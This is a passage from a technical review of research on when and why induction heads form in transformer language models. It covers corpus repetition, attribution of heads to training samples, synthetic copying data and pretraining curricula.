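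A more important reason is probably that the generator gave every token the same chance of repeating its successor. In real text, a first name may be followed by the same surname nearly every time, while "the" is followed by something new. Suppose tokens repeat their earlier successor 14% of the time on average, and that without copying, the model gives each successor a probability of 1%. If every token has the same 14% chance, a well-tuned head lowers the loss by about 0.25 nats each time a token recurs. If about one token in six has a 90% chance and the rest have none, a model that can tell them apart lowers it by about 0.60 nats on average. Copying can therefore help more in real text than its average reliability suggests. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much words differ in this way.

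The tokeniser also affects both figures. A tokeniser with a smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and the pieces of a recurring word form reliable pairs. For CC100 at 1,024 tokens, reliability was 12% with the LLaMA-3 tokeniser (vocabulary of about 128,000) and 17% with the T5 tokeniser (about 32,000).

Differences between corpora may affect when induction circuits form in much larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the induction circuit reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens in a model trained on the Pile, but after 20 to 23 billion in two models trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. All three models use about a billion parameters for each token. The difference fits the finding that more repetition makes the rise steeper, since the Pile is the most repetitive corpus in the table. But the models also differ in design, and nobody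 has varied the corpus alone at this size.

### Nine artificial languages

In the third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues asked whether repeated pairs are enough, or whether the language that produces them also matters. They built artificial languages of 10,000 tokens and varied three properties:

- *Dependence.* In some languages, the current token affected which token was likely to come next. In others it made no difference.
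- *Categories.* Some languages had groups of tokens with similar successors, rather as colour words tend to precede similar nouns.
- *Frequency distribution.* The token frequencies followed a Zipfian, a bell-shaped or a uniform distribution.

A language without dependence can't have categories, because all its tokens have the same successors, so nine combinations remained. The researchers sampled from each language, again imposing different levels of frequency and reliability.

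With frequency and reliability both at 10%, no language produced induction heads. With both at 90%, judged by the prefix-matching score, all six languages with dependence produced them and the three without it did not. Categories and the frequency distribution made no difference at either setting. They mattered only near the boundary, at 10% frequency and 30% reliability, where the one language that produced an induction head combined dependence, categories and Zipfian frequencies.

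This combination is interesting because natural language has all three properties and also has few reliable repeats at short contexts. But the result is weak evidence for a claim about Zipf's law, since it comes from one successful language at one setting. In the image experiments of Chan and colleagues, skew weakened in-context learning and mainly helped models to also memorise common classes.

The languages without dependence were also much harder to predict. Their next token had between 9.5 and 13.3 bits of uncertainty, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 bits in the languages with dependence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dependence from that of predictability.

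The result also depends on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues calculated how much each head's output raised the score of the correct token, and tested how well each model completed repeated pairs. On both measures, models trained on the languages without dependence did copy when frequency and reliability were 90%. This makes sense because the repeats imposed on the training data made copying useful whatever the underlying language. It is unclear how those models copied without a head that attends to the usual place, but the researchers suggest that the heads responsible may use a different mechanism.

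### What changes with the measure

In the other two experiments, the measures mostly agreed on whether induction heads formed, but agreed less on when they formed and how strong they were. When frequency and reliability were both 90%, the best heads had very high prefix-matching scores but contributed only moderately to the correct prediction, less than the best heads in models trained on fewer repeats. Some models near the boundary had strong heads by both measures but still completed few repeated pairs correctly.

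Accuracy also rose later than the prefix-matching score. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the version of the law fitted to accuracy puts the start of the rise at about 9,200 updates, compared with 2,800 for the prefix-matching score. Accuracy doesn't improve until the right token becomes the model's top choice, even if a new head has already moved that token from twenty-thousandth place to second. Studies that date induction heads by their effect on answers will therefore tend to give later dates than those that use attention.

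### Longer contexts in text and in recall tasks

In the associative recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, induction heads took almost five times as long to form when the number of pairs doubled. In web text, doubling the context length cut the number of updates needed by about a third. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to what the extra context contains. In the recall task, more pairs add distractors between the query and its only match, whereas in text, a longer context also contains more repeated pairs to learn from.

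They later refined this into three effects of a longer context: more tokens per update, more repetition, and a harder search for the right token. They suspect that the benefits of the first two effects level off while the search keeps getting harder. If so, heads should start to emerge later once the context is long enough. They did see later emergence at the longest contexts when training with a batch of 128 sequences and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but they caution that the cause is uncertain and the reversal may not be general.

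The six settings with three seeds show the same trend. With a batch of 16, each doubling of the context cut the updates by about 42% between 64 and 256 tokens, about 31% between 256 and 1,024, and only 11% between 1,024 and 2,048. Repetition also levels off. In CC100, doubling the context from 16 to 32 tokens nearly triples the reliability, while doubling it from 512 to 1,024 raises it by about a fifth. The law has a fixed exponent, so it can't capture this slowing and probably shouldn't be used for contexts far beyond 2,048 tokens.

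The training signal also differs. The recall task trains a network on one prediction per sequence, however long the sequence is. A language model learns from every token, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions per update. Measured in tokens read, longer contexts delayed the start in web text too, from 21 million tokens at a context of 64 to 94 million at 2,048. The two studies therefore conflict partly because they measure training differently.

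The number of predictions can't be the whole explanation. Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, and each training sequence follows one of 256 rules that the network must work out from earlier steps. The network learns from every cell, as a language model learns from every token. Wider rows made the initial plateau longer, even when the researchers held the number of tokens per update fixed. With 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 updates. Nudging the attention towards the right cells shortened the plateau to about 100 updates at every width, so the difficulty was evidently in finding where to attend.

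Adding more steps to each sequence, with the width unchanged, first shortened the plateau and then lengthened it. It shortened at first because one or two steps are barely enough to identify which rule applies. Aoyama and colleagues suspect this kind of reversal in text. The comparison is only an analogy, since the cells to attend to are always in the same relative place, whereas an induction head has to find its match by content.

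### Repetition and the start of the rise

The results also conflict on the effect of repetition. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the query's pair within a sequence made recall emerge about four times sooner. In web text, more repetition made the rise steeper but did not clearly make it happen earlier.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of onset. Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy reached 5%, while Aoyama and colleagues looked for the bend where the rise begins. Suppose two models both start to improve at update 1,000, but one needs 3,000 more updates to reach a fixed level and the other needs 1,500. Their onsets are the same if measured at the bend, but fall at updates 4,000 and 2,500 if measured at the fixed level. If Aoyama and colleagues had used a fixed level, the steeper rise would have counted as earlier emergence.

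The web-text experiment was also a weaker test. Raising the share of chunks with a repeated pair from 40% to 100% increases the number of useful chunks only 2.5-fold. The experiment compared seven models, whose snapshots were up to 10 million tokens apart in the range where heads form at this context length. It could easily have missed a modest shift, and the correlation of −0.64 was in the expected direction.

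There may also be a real difference. In the recall task, copying is the only thing to learn. A language model first learns which words are common and which words tend to follow which, and earlier studies found that induction heads form after this stage. In text, the time this takes may largely determine when the head starts to form, and repetition may determine how fast it develops after that. This would fit the results of Aoyama and colleagues, but they did not test it. One could test it by raising the repetition after a model has learned common word pairs and seeing whether the head then forms at once.

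### Chance and model size

Models trained on identical data can differ in when they learn to copy. In the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the starting points typically varied by 2% to 16%. Baherwani and colleagues found far larger differences in when Pythia models of the same size learned to complete a repeated string of digits. All ten versions learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

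The two studies measured different things, so this result may not contradict the law, in which model size plays no part. Under the law, the rise should start after about 390 updates with Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context of 2,048 tokens. Models learn to complete the string of digits much later. When Baherwani and colleagues trained new models of 160 million parameters on different web text, none could complete the string after 5,000 updates, which they suspect was due to the change of data. Even small models learned early to pass an easier test, completing a repeated word such as "attention" from its first piece. The random delays therefore seem to affect harder uses of copying more than the first appearance of an induction head.

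In the string task, a single model began to complete different strings at different points in training, although the heads that mattered for one string often mattered for another. In the 410-million-parameter models, the 16 most important heads for two strings overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns the copying mechanism once but learns separately when to apply it.

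The evidence that model size has no effect on the first appearance is weaker than the law implies. The six Pythia models provide the only data above 350 million parameters. They suit the comparison because they share the same batch size, context length and training data. But the public snapshots nearest to update 390 are at updates 256 and 512, so an effect of size smaller than a factor of two could be hard to see. The statistical uncertainty is similarly large, since a model with 100 times as many parameters might need anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates.

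The boundary in frequency and reliability has never been tested this way, because every model used to find it had two layers, 50 million parameters and a context of 64 tokens. A larger model might need more repetition if it learns common pairs faster, just as Park and colleagues' wider network needed more Markov chains. It might instead need less if having more heads makes one of them more likely to learn the right pattern. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that this is why adding heads improved learning in their synthetic tasks.

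Chance also affects where in a network the circuit forms. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use any of three pairs of heads. Musat and colleagues found that the starting weights determine which pair it uses, but they could not reduce the outcome to a simple rule. This does not affect the results of Aoyama and colleagues, because they took the highest score of any head, but a study that followed one head across several runs could mistake a change of location for a failure to form.

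## Which documents in a real corpus build induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues varied how much repetition a corpus contained, but not which kinds of document it came from. A large corpus mixes novels, source code, legal opinions and machine-generated junk, and these may contribute very unequally to induction heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced individual heads to the training samples that contributed most to their formation. They then retrained the models with those samples removed or duplicated.

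### Scoring samples by their effect on one head

The most direct way to find out what a training sample contributes is to train the model again without it. For a million samples, that would take a million training runs. An influence function instead estimates how some measured quantity f would change if training gave a sample z slightly more weight:

$$I(z,f)=-\,\nabla f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

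Here L(z) is the loss on the sample, so training on the sample moves the model's weights in the direction −∇L(z). Moving them in the direction ∇f raises f fastest. The influence is positive if the two directions broadly agree.

The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Suppose a sample pushes equally hard on two weights, but the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one of them. Changing that weight raises the loss on the rest of the training data much more, so the formula counts the push on it only a hundredth as much.

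Chen and colleagues chose an f that measures copying by a single head. They gave the model a repeated block of random tokens and added up how much the head's output raised the model's scores for the tokens that copying would predict. They calculated the gradients and curvature for that head's weights alone. This limits the computation to about 12 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 for one with 7 billion. But it leaves out indirect effects, such as when a sample helps an induction head by improving the previous-token head that the induction head depends on.

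The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is not true while a head is still forming. Chen and colleagues also had to approximate H, which is far too large to calculate exactly. The scores are therefore predictions, and confirming them requires retraining.

### Deleting and duplicating the top tenth

The retraining tests used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. In each model, Chen and colleagues picked one strong induction head and scored every training sample in a window of 800 to 1,200 updates around the time the head formed, which covered 0.8 to 1.2 million samples of 2,048 tokens each. They then repeated the training with the original settings and data order, but either ignored the gradients from roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the samples or inserted a second copy of them.

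Deleting the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The same was true of previous-token heads, with samples chosen for their effect on those heads. (Each duplicated sample appeared only one extra time, far short of the hundreds of repeats that damaged copying in the models of Hernandez and colleagues.)

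To measure the heads, Chen and colleagues used a test with a block of random tokens. They varied the block's length between 8 and 20 tokens, which ruled out high scores from a fixed-distance rule. They also removed the head from the 14-million-parameter model and recorded how much the model's score for the correct token fell on a copying task. The training runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on the attention measure.

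Tracking one head can miss changes in others. In the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. In the 14-million-parameter model, changes were no larger than about 0.1 and mostly went in the same direction. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, and the top samples for different induction heads overlapped much more with one another than with those for other kinds of head. The influential samples therefore seem to support copying in general, whichever heads do it.

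### XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings

The highest-scoring samples are extremely repetitive. One is an XML file of colour settings for a computer terminal, in which long strings of encoded data recur with small changes. Another is a database listing of law degrees at a Romanian university, with the same web address and access code in row after row. Others include program code, a LaTeX discussion of topological spaces, and a string of "Aczg" repeated many times. Chen and colleagues say that LaTeX and XML predominate, but they show examples rather than counts.

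These samples are what one would expect from how much copying can lower a model's loss. A model can't predict a string of encoded data from its weights, but a second appearance of the string may match the first almost exactly. If the weights give the correct token a probability of 0.001 and copying raises it to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 6.8 nats. In a repeated string of 100 such tokens, copying can achieve that reduction nearly 100 times. A novel that mentions the same character every few pages provides far fewer chances to copy, and less reliable ones.

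Repetition alone doesn't fully explain the scores. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set that matched the influential samples in source, entropy (a measure of unpredictability), and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. Adding the influential samples still sped up the head's formation more than adding the comparison set did. The difference could lie in how reliably the pairs repeat, which mattered more than frequency in experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

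Chen and colleagues also scored samples for two larger models, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. Many of the top samples repeat a pattern more than an exact string. One lists misspelled versions of "magnesium hydroxide chewable tablets", another gives a figure for each month, and a third lists words beginning with "emb" alphabetically. This may mean that heads in larger models learn looser matching. The evidence is weaker than the Pythia results because retraining models this large was too expensive and the comparison rests on a few examples.

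### Half the influence in a tenth of the samples

In the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total positive influence, which suggests that a small part of the corpus contributes much of the head's growth. But the head kept growing when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the samples in the window, and models trained with deletions or duplicates eventually reached similar scores.

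Chen and colleagues chose the ignored samples at random, which makes the 95% result less surprising. The remaining 5% contained the same mix of documents, including the same share of XML and LaTeX, so on average they pushed the weights in the same direction. The main change was that each update was noisier, because it used about 51 samples instead of 1,024. According to the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, a batch one twentieth the size should need only about three times as many updates before a head starts to emerge.

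Deleting the most influential samples is different because it changes the mix. The effect is larger still because some samples have negative influence. Suppose the positive scores add up to 100 and the negative ones to −40, for a net influence of 60. Deleting the samples that supply half of the positive influence would leave a net influence of only 10. The actual totals are unpublished, except that the positive influence is reported to be substantially larger, but the example shows how removing a tenth of the samples could slow a head's formation considerably without stopping it.

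Chen and colleagues take the similar final scores as a sign that the head is a product of the whole corpus and that the influential samples only change how fast it forms. But they deleted samples only from the window around the head's formation, so their results don't show what would happen in a corpus that never contained such samples. Heads may fail to form in such a corpus, as they did for Aoyama and colleagues when too few chunks of web text contained a repeated pair.

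### Repeated tokens instead of whole documents

Deleting a document removes all of its text, repetitive or not, and leaves the repeated pairs in every other document. To remove more of the incentive to copy, researchers have to work with individual tokens. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to identify the relevant tokens. It estimates how a small change in the training data would affect each head of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs.

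Their method makes many small random changes to the weights of a trained model. Let φ_C be the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of head C change, L the overall loss, and ℓ the loss on one particular token. The head's susceptibility to that token is

$$\chi=-\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_C,\;\ell-L)$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Baker and colleagues then subtracted each head's average over all tokens. A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the model in general tend to harm its prediction of this token in particular. The head therefore probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

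Each token thus has one number per head. Baker and colleagues analyzed these numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data. The strongest pattern concerned where words begin and end. In all four models they trained, the second strongest separated repeated pairs from word endings, and also separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second.

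Baker and colleagues counted a repeated pair only if the second token normally follows the first at most 5% of the time. They also excluded pairs containing very common tokens such as "the". The remaining pairs are those where copying improves prediction the most.

Susceptibilities describe a model at one point in training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that they come from sampling around fixed weights rather than from further training. They can therefore link a head to a type of data without showing that the data built the head.

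In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained models of the same design on the same text, but changed how much certain tokens counted towards the loss. These were the tokens furthest towards the repeated-pair end of the pattern that Baker and colleagues found. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each weighting.

With a weight of zero on these tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of four often had three.

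This result is much stronger than the delay Chen and colleagues saw, probably because the experiment removed the reward for copying from the whole training set throughout training. It also fits their view that no small set of documents is essential. An induction head can apparently form without the most repetitive tenth of the samples, as long as the rest contain repeated pairs.

A weight of zero also changed how heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, but these side effects alone would not easily explain the near absence of induction heads. The models were also tiny, and they went through the same data several times because susceptibilities take a lot of compute to calculate.

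### When the repeated pairs arrive

Chen and colleagues found influential samples spread evenly over the window they studied, with no surge when the head's score jumped. They also replaced the influential samples from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, and samples from each period worked better than random ones. They conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation and that influential samples speed this up.

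The experiment shows that influential samples from different parts of the corpus are interchangeable. But all the replacement samples entered training at the same point, whatever part of the corpus they came from, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model benefits equally from repetition at every stage of training.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tested the timing directly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on text from the Pile and made repeated pairs count four times as much towards the loss for 500 updates. They varied when these updates came and kept the starting weights and data order the same.

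Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around update 7,000. Extra weight before update 1,500 delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. Between updates 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to the timing. From update 4,000 or 5,000, it raised the score sharply within the 500 updates, and heads formed as early as update 5,000.

A different kind of influence function predicted this. It measures whether the losses on two tokens rise and fall together when the model's weights change slightly, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. The measure indicated that learning one repeated pair interfered with learning others early in training but increasingly helped later. At that later stage, extra training weight sped up the head's formation.

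The result supports the idea that a language model has to learn other things before repetition can speed up the formation of induction heads, but it doesn't show what those things are. Common word pairs and the previous-token head are plausible candidates. Each period had only one run, so the exact boundaries may well depend on chance.

Wang and Murfet gave repeated pairs extra weight from the beginning, and induction heads formed sooner. This seems to conflict with the harm from early weighting, but the extra weight continued through the later period, when it helps, which may have outweighed any early harm. They also chose the tokens differently.

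### One induction head for code

The documents that build induction heads may also influence what each head copies best. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied this using the same small design as Baker and colleagues. Their measure, the refined local learning coefficient, is higher when a head's weights must be set more precisely to keep the loss low on a chosen type of text. If halving the permitted rise in the loss shrinks the range of acceptable weights to a quarter, the coefficient is 2, because log₂ 4 = 2.

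At the end of training, the two induction heads in Wang and colleagues' model had almost identical coefficients on the Pile as a whole. Both coefficients were higher on program code, but one was much higher. Heads that mainly stored common phrases had lower coefficients on code than on the Pile. Wang and colleagues also disabled each induction head to see which predictions got worse. Disabling the head with the higher coefficient on code did the most damage to predictions of repeats, mostly those with punctuation and special characters. For the other head, the most affected repeats were closer to ordinary language.

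Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest that code could have shaped this head, because code is full of repeated variable names and syntax, but they did not train a model without code to check. They also warn that the coefficients are estimates whose order is more reliable than their size. The specialisation is compatible with the overlap that Chen and colleagues found between induction heads, since heads can learn to copy from largely the same documents and still take on different roles.

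### Synthetic versions of the influential samples

If the structure of the influential samples matters more than their content, artificial text with the same structure should also help. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples from the smallest model as templates, which yielded about 900 different ones. They then used it to write a short program for each template that generates new examples. This method is more elaborate than adding plain copied snippets to the training data.

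The table shows the induction head's score at the end of the training window, with and without the synthetic samples.

| Model size (parameters) | Samples added | Score without | Score with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 11% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 16% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 10% |

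In each model, the score rose by about 0.05. Templates from the smallest model worked in all the others. In the largest model, they worked better than templates from its own influential samples, which raised the score by less than 3%. Using a small model to supply templates for a larger one could reduce the compute the method needs. But the table gives a single score for each condition, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two sets of templates is chance. The increases may also be temporary. The other variants ended at similar scores, which suggests that synthetic samples speed up the head's development without raising its final score.

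In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues compared synthetic samples with equal numbers of influential natural ones. The synthetic samples did better at sizes up to 50,000, but the natural ones did better at 100,000. The researchers suggest the synthetic samples lacked variety at that size, since 900 templates had to produce about 110 samples each. Natural samples are less regular but use a wider range of words and structures. A lack of variety also favoured the positional shortcut, although nobody has shown that the synthetic samples taught the model a shortcut.

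Chen and colleagues found that natural samples worked better when spread over 500 updates than when inserted all at once. Spreading out synthetic samples helped when there were few of them but not when there were many, and the reason is unclear. In three of the models, adding the samples did not noticeably harm general language modelling or factual recall.

### Effects on in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured how much context helped the retrained models predict Wikipedia text. They used the in-context learning score, but with the average loss over the first 50 tokens in place of the loss at the 50th. The models gained less from context when deletions held back the induction head, and more when duplicates sped up its formation.

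Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that the choice of samples affects both. It can't show that the samples affect in-context learning through the heads, as they partly acknowledge when they mention possible confounders. A long XML file may also teach a model to keep track of the topic, the format or the nesting of brackets, all of which make later tokens easier to predict. Disabling the induction heads in each retrained model would be a better test. If the differences in the in-context learning score then disappeared, the heads would be the likely cause.

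Two earlier studies traced in-context learning to training data without measuring any heads. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023), Han, Simig and colleagues used gradients to find a small set of pretraining samples that supported few-shot learning. Further training on this set improved few-shot performance by up to 18%. The samples contained more rare tokens than random ones but were no closer in subject to the test tasks.

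Distant context helped less than average in predicting these supportive samples. This seems to be the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, since distant context should help a great deal in a file full of long repeats. The stage of training may explain the difference. Han and colleagues started from a fully pretrained model, which could presumably copy already and had little left to learn from simple repeats, while Chen and colleagues scored samples when the model was still learning to copy.

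Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template. They identified these pairs by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. Removing parallel structures from the pretraining data reduced few-shot accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for removing random text. The drop persisted when they did not count exact repeats of token sequences as parallel structures, so few-shot learning seems to draw on looser similarities than the exact match that defines an induction head. They did not examine attention, so it is unknown whether removing those similarities would also weaken induction heads.

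## Adding copying data and curricula to pretraining

Chen and colleagues' synthetic samples strengthened induction heads, but stronger heads may not make a better model. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by mixing simple copying exercises into the pretraining data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, strong induction heads appeared in shallower layers. None of the models became clearly better at few-shot learning, and all became worse at predicting ordinary text.

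### Copying exercises mixed into ordinary text

Each exercise consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens in either the same order or reversed. With three tokens instead of 20, a forward exercise would be "A B C – A B C" and a reversed one "A B C – C B A". Sabry and Belz trained one version of each model on natural text alone and three others on natural text with forward exercises, reversed exercises or an equal mix of the two. The natural text came from the Pile. They trained each version with three random seeds.

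At the start of training, each natural text sample had a 50% chance of having an exercise placed before it. This chance fell steadily to zero by the end. All versions of a given size used the same amount of compute, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

The table shows the finished models' perplexity on unseen text from the Pile and their performance on 19 small tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

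| Measure | Model size | Natural text only | Forward | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Perplexity | 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Perplexity | 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Accuracy on small tasks | 0.13 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Accuracy on small tasks | 0.5 billion | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
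| Accuracy on small tasks | 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

Forward exercises raised the loss by 0.17 nats per token in the smallest model and by 0.06 in the largest. Trial runs with the smallest model suggest that the increase depended more on the rate of exercises than on their length. At a starting rate of 25%, forward spans of 5, 20 and 500 tokens gave perplexities of 23.8, 23.9 and 24.0, although the longest exercise has about 90 times as many tokens as the shortest. Starting rates of 50% and 100% raised perplexity to 26.0 and 31.4.

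The damage therefore depended on the number of exercises and hardly on their length. This would be expected if each exercise, however short, took a training slot from a natural text sample. In that case, exercises took between a fifth and a quarter of the slots in the main runs, and much of the damage may come from the missing text. Sabry and Belz mention displaced text as a possible factor.

They also tested the models on 14 standard few-shot benchmarks. At each model size, the four versions' average scores were within 1.1 percentage points of one another. This is weak evidence that the exercises were harmless, because the models were too small to do much better than guess on many of the benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, no version scored above 28%.

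The 19 small tasks are more informative, at least for the largest model. They include capitalising a word, naming the next day of the week and picking the first item in a list. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text picked the first of three items correctly 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained with forward exercises. Picking the first item is a copying task, so practice at copying evidently did not help with copying in general. Matching tokens doesn't help with this task, because the model has to infer from the examples that the answer is always the first item.

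### Heads that a model has and heads that it needs

Sabry and Belz scored the attention heads on repeated sequences of 500 random tokens and kept the highest-scoring head in each layer. At the two smaller model sizes, models trained with exercises had strong induction heads about three and two layers closer to the input than models trained on natural text. The researchers scored only the finished models, so their results don't show whether the exercises made induction heads form sooner in training.

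At 1 billion parameters, the pattern reversed. The model trained on natural text had strong heads in shallower layers and higher scores there. In 12 of its 30 layers, the best head showed some copying, compared with six layers in the model trained with forward exercises. The paper's summary, that the exercises reliably increase induction-head activity, therefore doesn't hold for the largest model.

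A high score shows that a model has an induction head but not that it depends on one. Other heads may do the same thing, the task may not require copying, or later layers may make little use of the head's output. To test for dependence, Sabry and Belz disabled the best-scoring head in every layer and remeasured accuracy on the 19 small tasks. The table shows the change relative to each intact model's accuracy.

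| Model size | Natural text only | Forward | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% | −5.3% | −19.2% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% | −8.3% | −12.5% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% |

Disabling the same number of random heads did less harm. In the largest models, it changed accuracy by between −4.0% and +0.7%. The results for the smallest models are very noisy. Disabling random heads raised the accuracy of the one trained on natural text by 17%, but this is less than one percentage point because its accuracy started at only 5.3%.

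At every size, the model trained on natural text lost the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text concentrates copying in a few heads that the model needs, while the exercises produce spare heads that can replace one another. Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but the test can't establish it because it disabled 30 heads in each of the largest models, whatever their scores. By the count above, 12 of these heads did some copying in the model trained on natural text, but only six did in the model trained with forward exercises. The test may simply have disabled more induction heads in the first model.

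The smaller loss also gave no practical advantage. The largest natural-text model fell by 19.5%, from 20.0% to about 16.1%, which is still better than the 15.2% that the intact model with forward exercises achieved. A model that gains less from its examples also has less of that gain to lose. To test for redundancy more directly, one could disable induction heads one at a time, in order of score, and count how many each model can lose before it stops copying.

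### Why reversed copying left no matching heads

A head for reversed copying, or anti-induction head, would predict the token that came before an earlier occurrence of the current one. In "A B C – C B", the next token is A. The last B can attend to the first B, where a previous-token head has recorded that A came before it. The circuit needs the same two parts as ordinary induction, except that the second head attends to the matching token itself instead of the one after it.

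Reversed exercises did not produce anti-induction heads. The highest anti-induction score in any of the main runs was about 0.04, and it came from a model trained with *forward* exercises. The failure can't be because transformers are unable to learn the circuit. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) proved that reversed copying is no harder than forward copying within a formal model of which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and still solve on longer ones.

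Pretrained models nevertheless perform better in the forward direction. Veitsman and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of up to 50 letters and digits. Every model was better at naming the character after a given one than the character before it, and better at copying a string forwards than backwards. In a more practical task, the Llama models could list a series of software changes in the given order almost perfectly but made more mistakes when they had to reverse the order.

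Fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to copy strings in which no token repeats removed its bias toward forward copying. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, the model copied strings of up to 200 perfectly in either direction. Training on reversed copying had strengthened its anti-induction heads. Disabling those heads ruined reversed copying and left forward copying intact, while disabling induction heads did the opposite. The bias therefore comes from the pretraining data, which presumably contain far more phrases that recur in the same order than phrases that recur backwards.

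Several differences could explain why fine-tuning worked and the exercises did not:

- GPT-2 trained on nothing but the copying task during fine-tuning, whereas the exercises competed with natural text that rewarded forward copying throughout.
- The fine-tuning strings varied in length and position. The exercises always had 20 tokens, so a model could learn to reverse them by counting positions, without matching any tokens.
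- The rate of exercises had fallen to zero by the time Sabry and Belz scored the heads. A head that was useful only for reversing random strings would have had less and less reason to persist, and the penalty on large weights would have worked against it.

The low scores also don't prove that the models failed to learn reversal. Sabry and Belz measured anti-induction on sequences that repeat in the forward direction. This test should still detect a head that matches tokens, but it would miss one that counts positions.

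### Why samples chosen by attribution may have done better

The two studies agree more than they seem to, although Sabry and Belz's results look much less encouraging than those of Chen and colleagues. Both produced stronger or more numerous induction heads in small models, the only size that Chen and colleagues retrained. Chen and colleagues also judged their synthetic samples mainly by the score of one head, a kind of evidence that Sabry and Belz consider insufficient.

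Timing is probably an important difference. Chen and colleagues added samples around the time the head was forming. Heads in all of Sabry and Belz's models should have started to form after about 1,700 updates, or 110 million tokens, according to the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted. The smallest model trained on 2.6 billion tokens and the largest on about 20 billion, so more than 90% of the smallest model's exercises and about 99% of the largest's would have come after heads had begun to form from natural text alone.

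Chen and colleagues also built their samples from hundreds of templates, while Sabry and Belz used one layout. In a forward exercise, the token to copy is always 20 places back, so a model could rely on position alone. Strings of random tokens are also easy to tell apart from prose, so a model could learn to copy within them without becoming more likely to copy a name in a news story. Nobody has tested both kinds of data with the same schedule, compute and measures.

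### Copying first and language afterwards

Other researchers put artificial data in a separate phase before any natural text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, did this with several formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the copy language, every string is a sequence followed by its repeat, such as "123123". In the bracket languages, every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type. The brackets may nest, as in "([ ])", or cross, as in "([ )]".

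After this first phase, a model with 160 million parameters trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Hu and colleagues measured its loss on new web text and on short stories in which someone writes down a list of words and later reads it out. A model that copies well should have low loss on the repeated list.

| First phase | Loss on web text | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 3.393 |
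| Copy language | 3.792 | 3.341 |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 | 3.338 |
| Crossing brackets | 3.741 | 3.297 |
| Web text | 3.754 | 3.354 |
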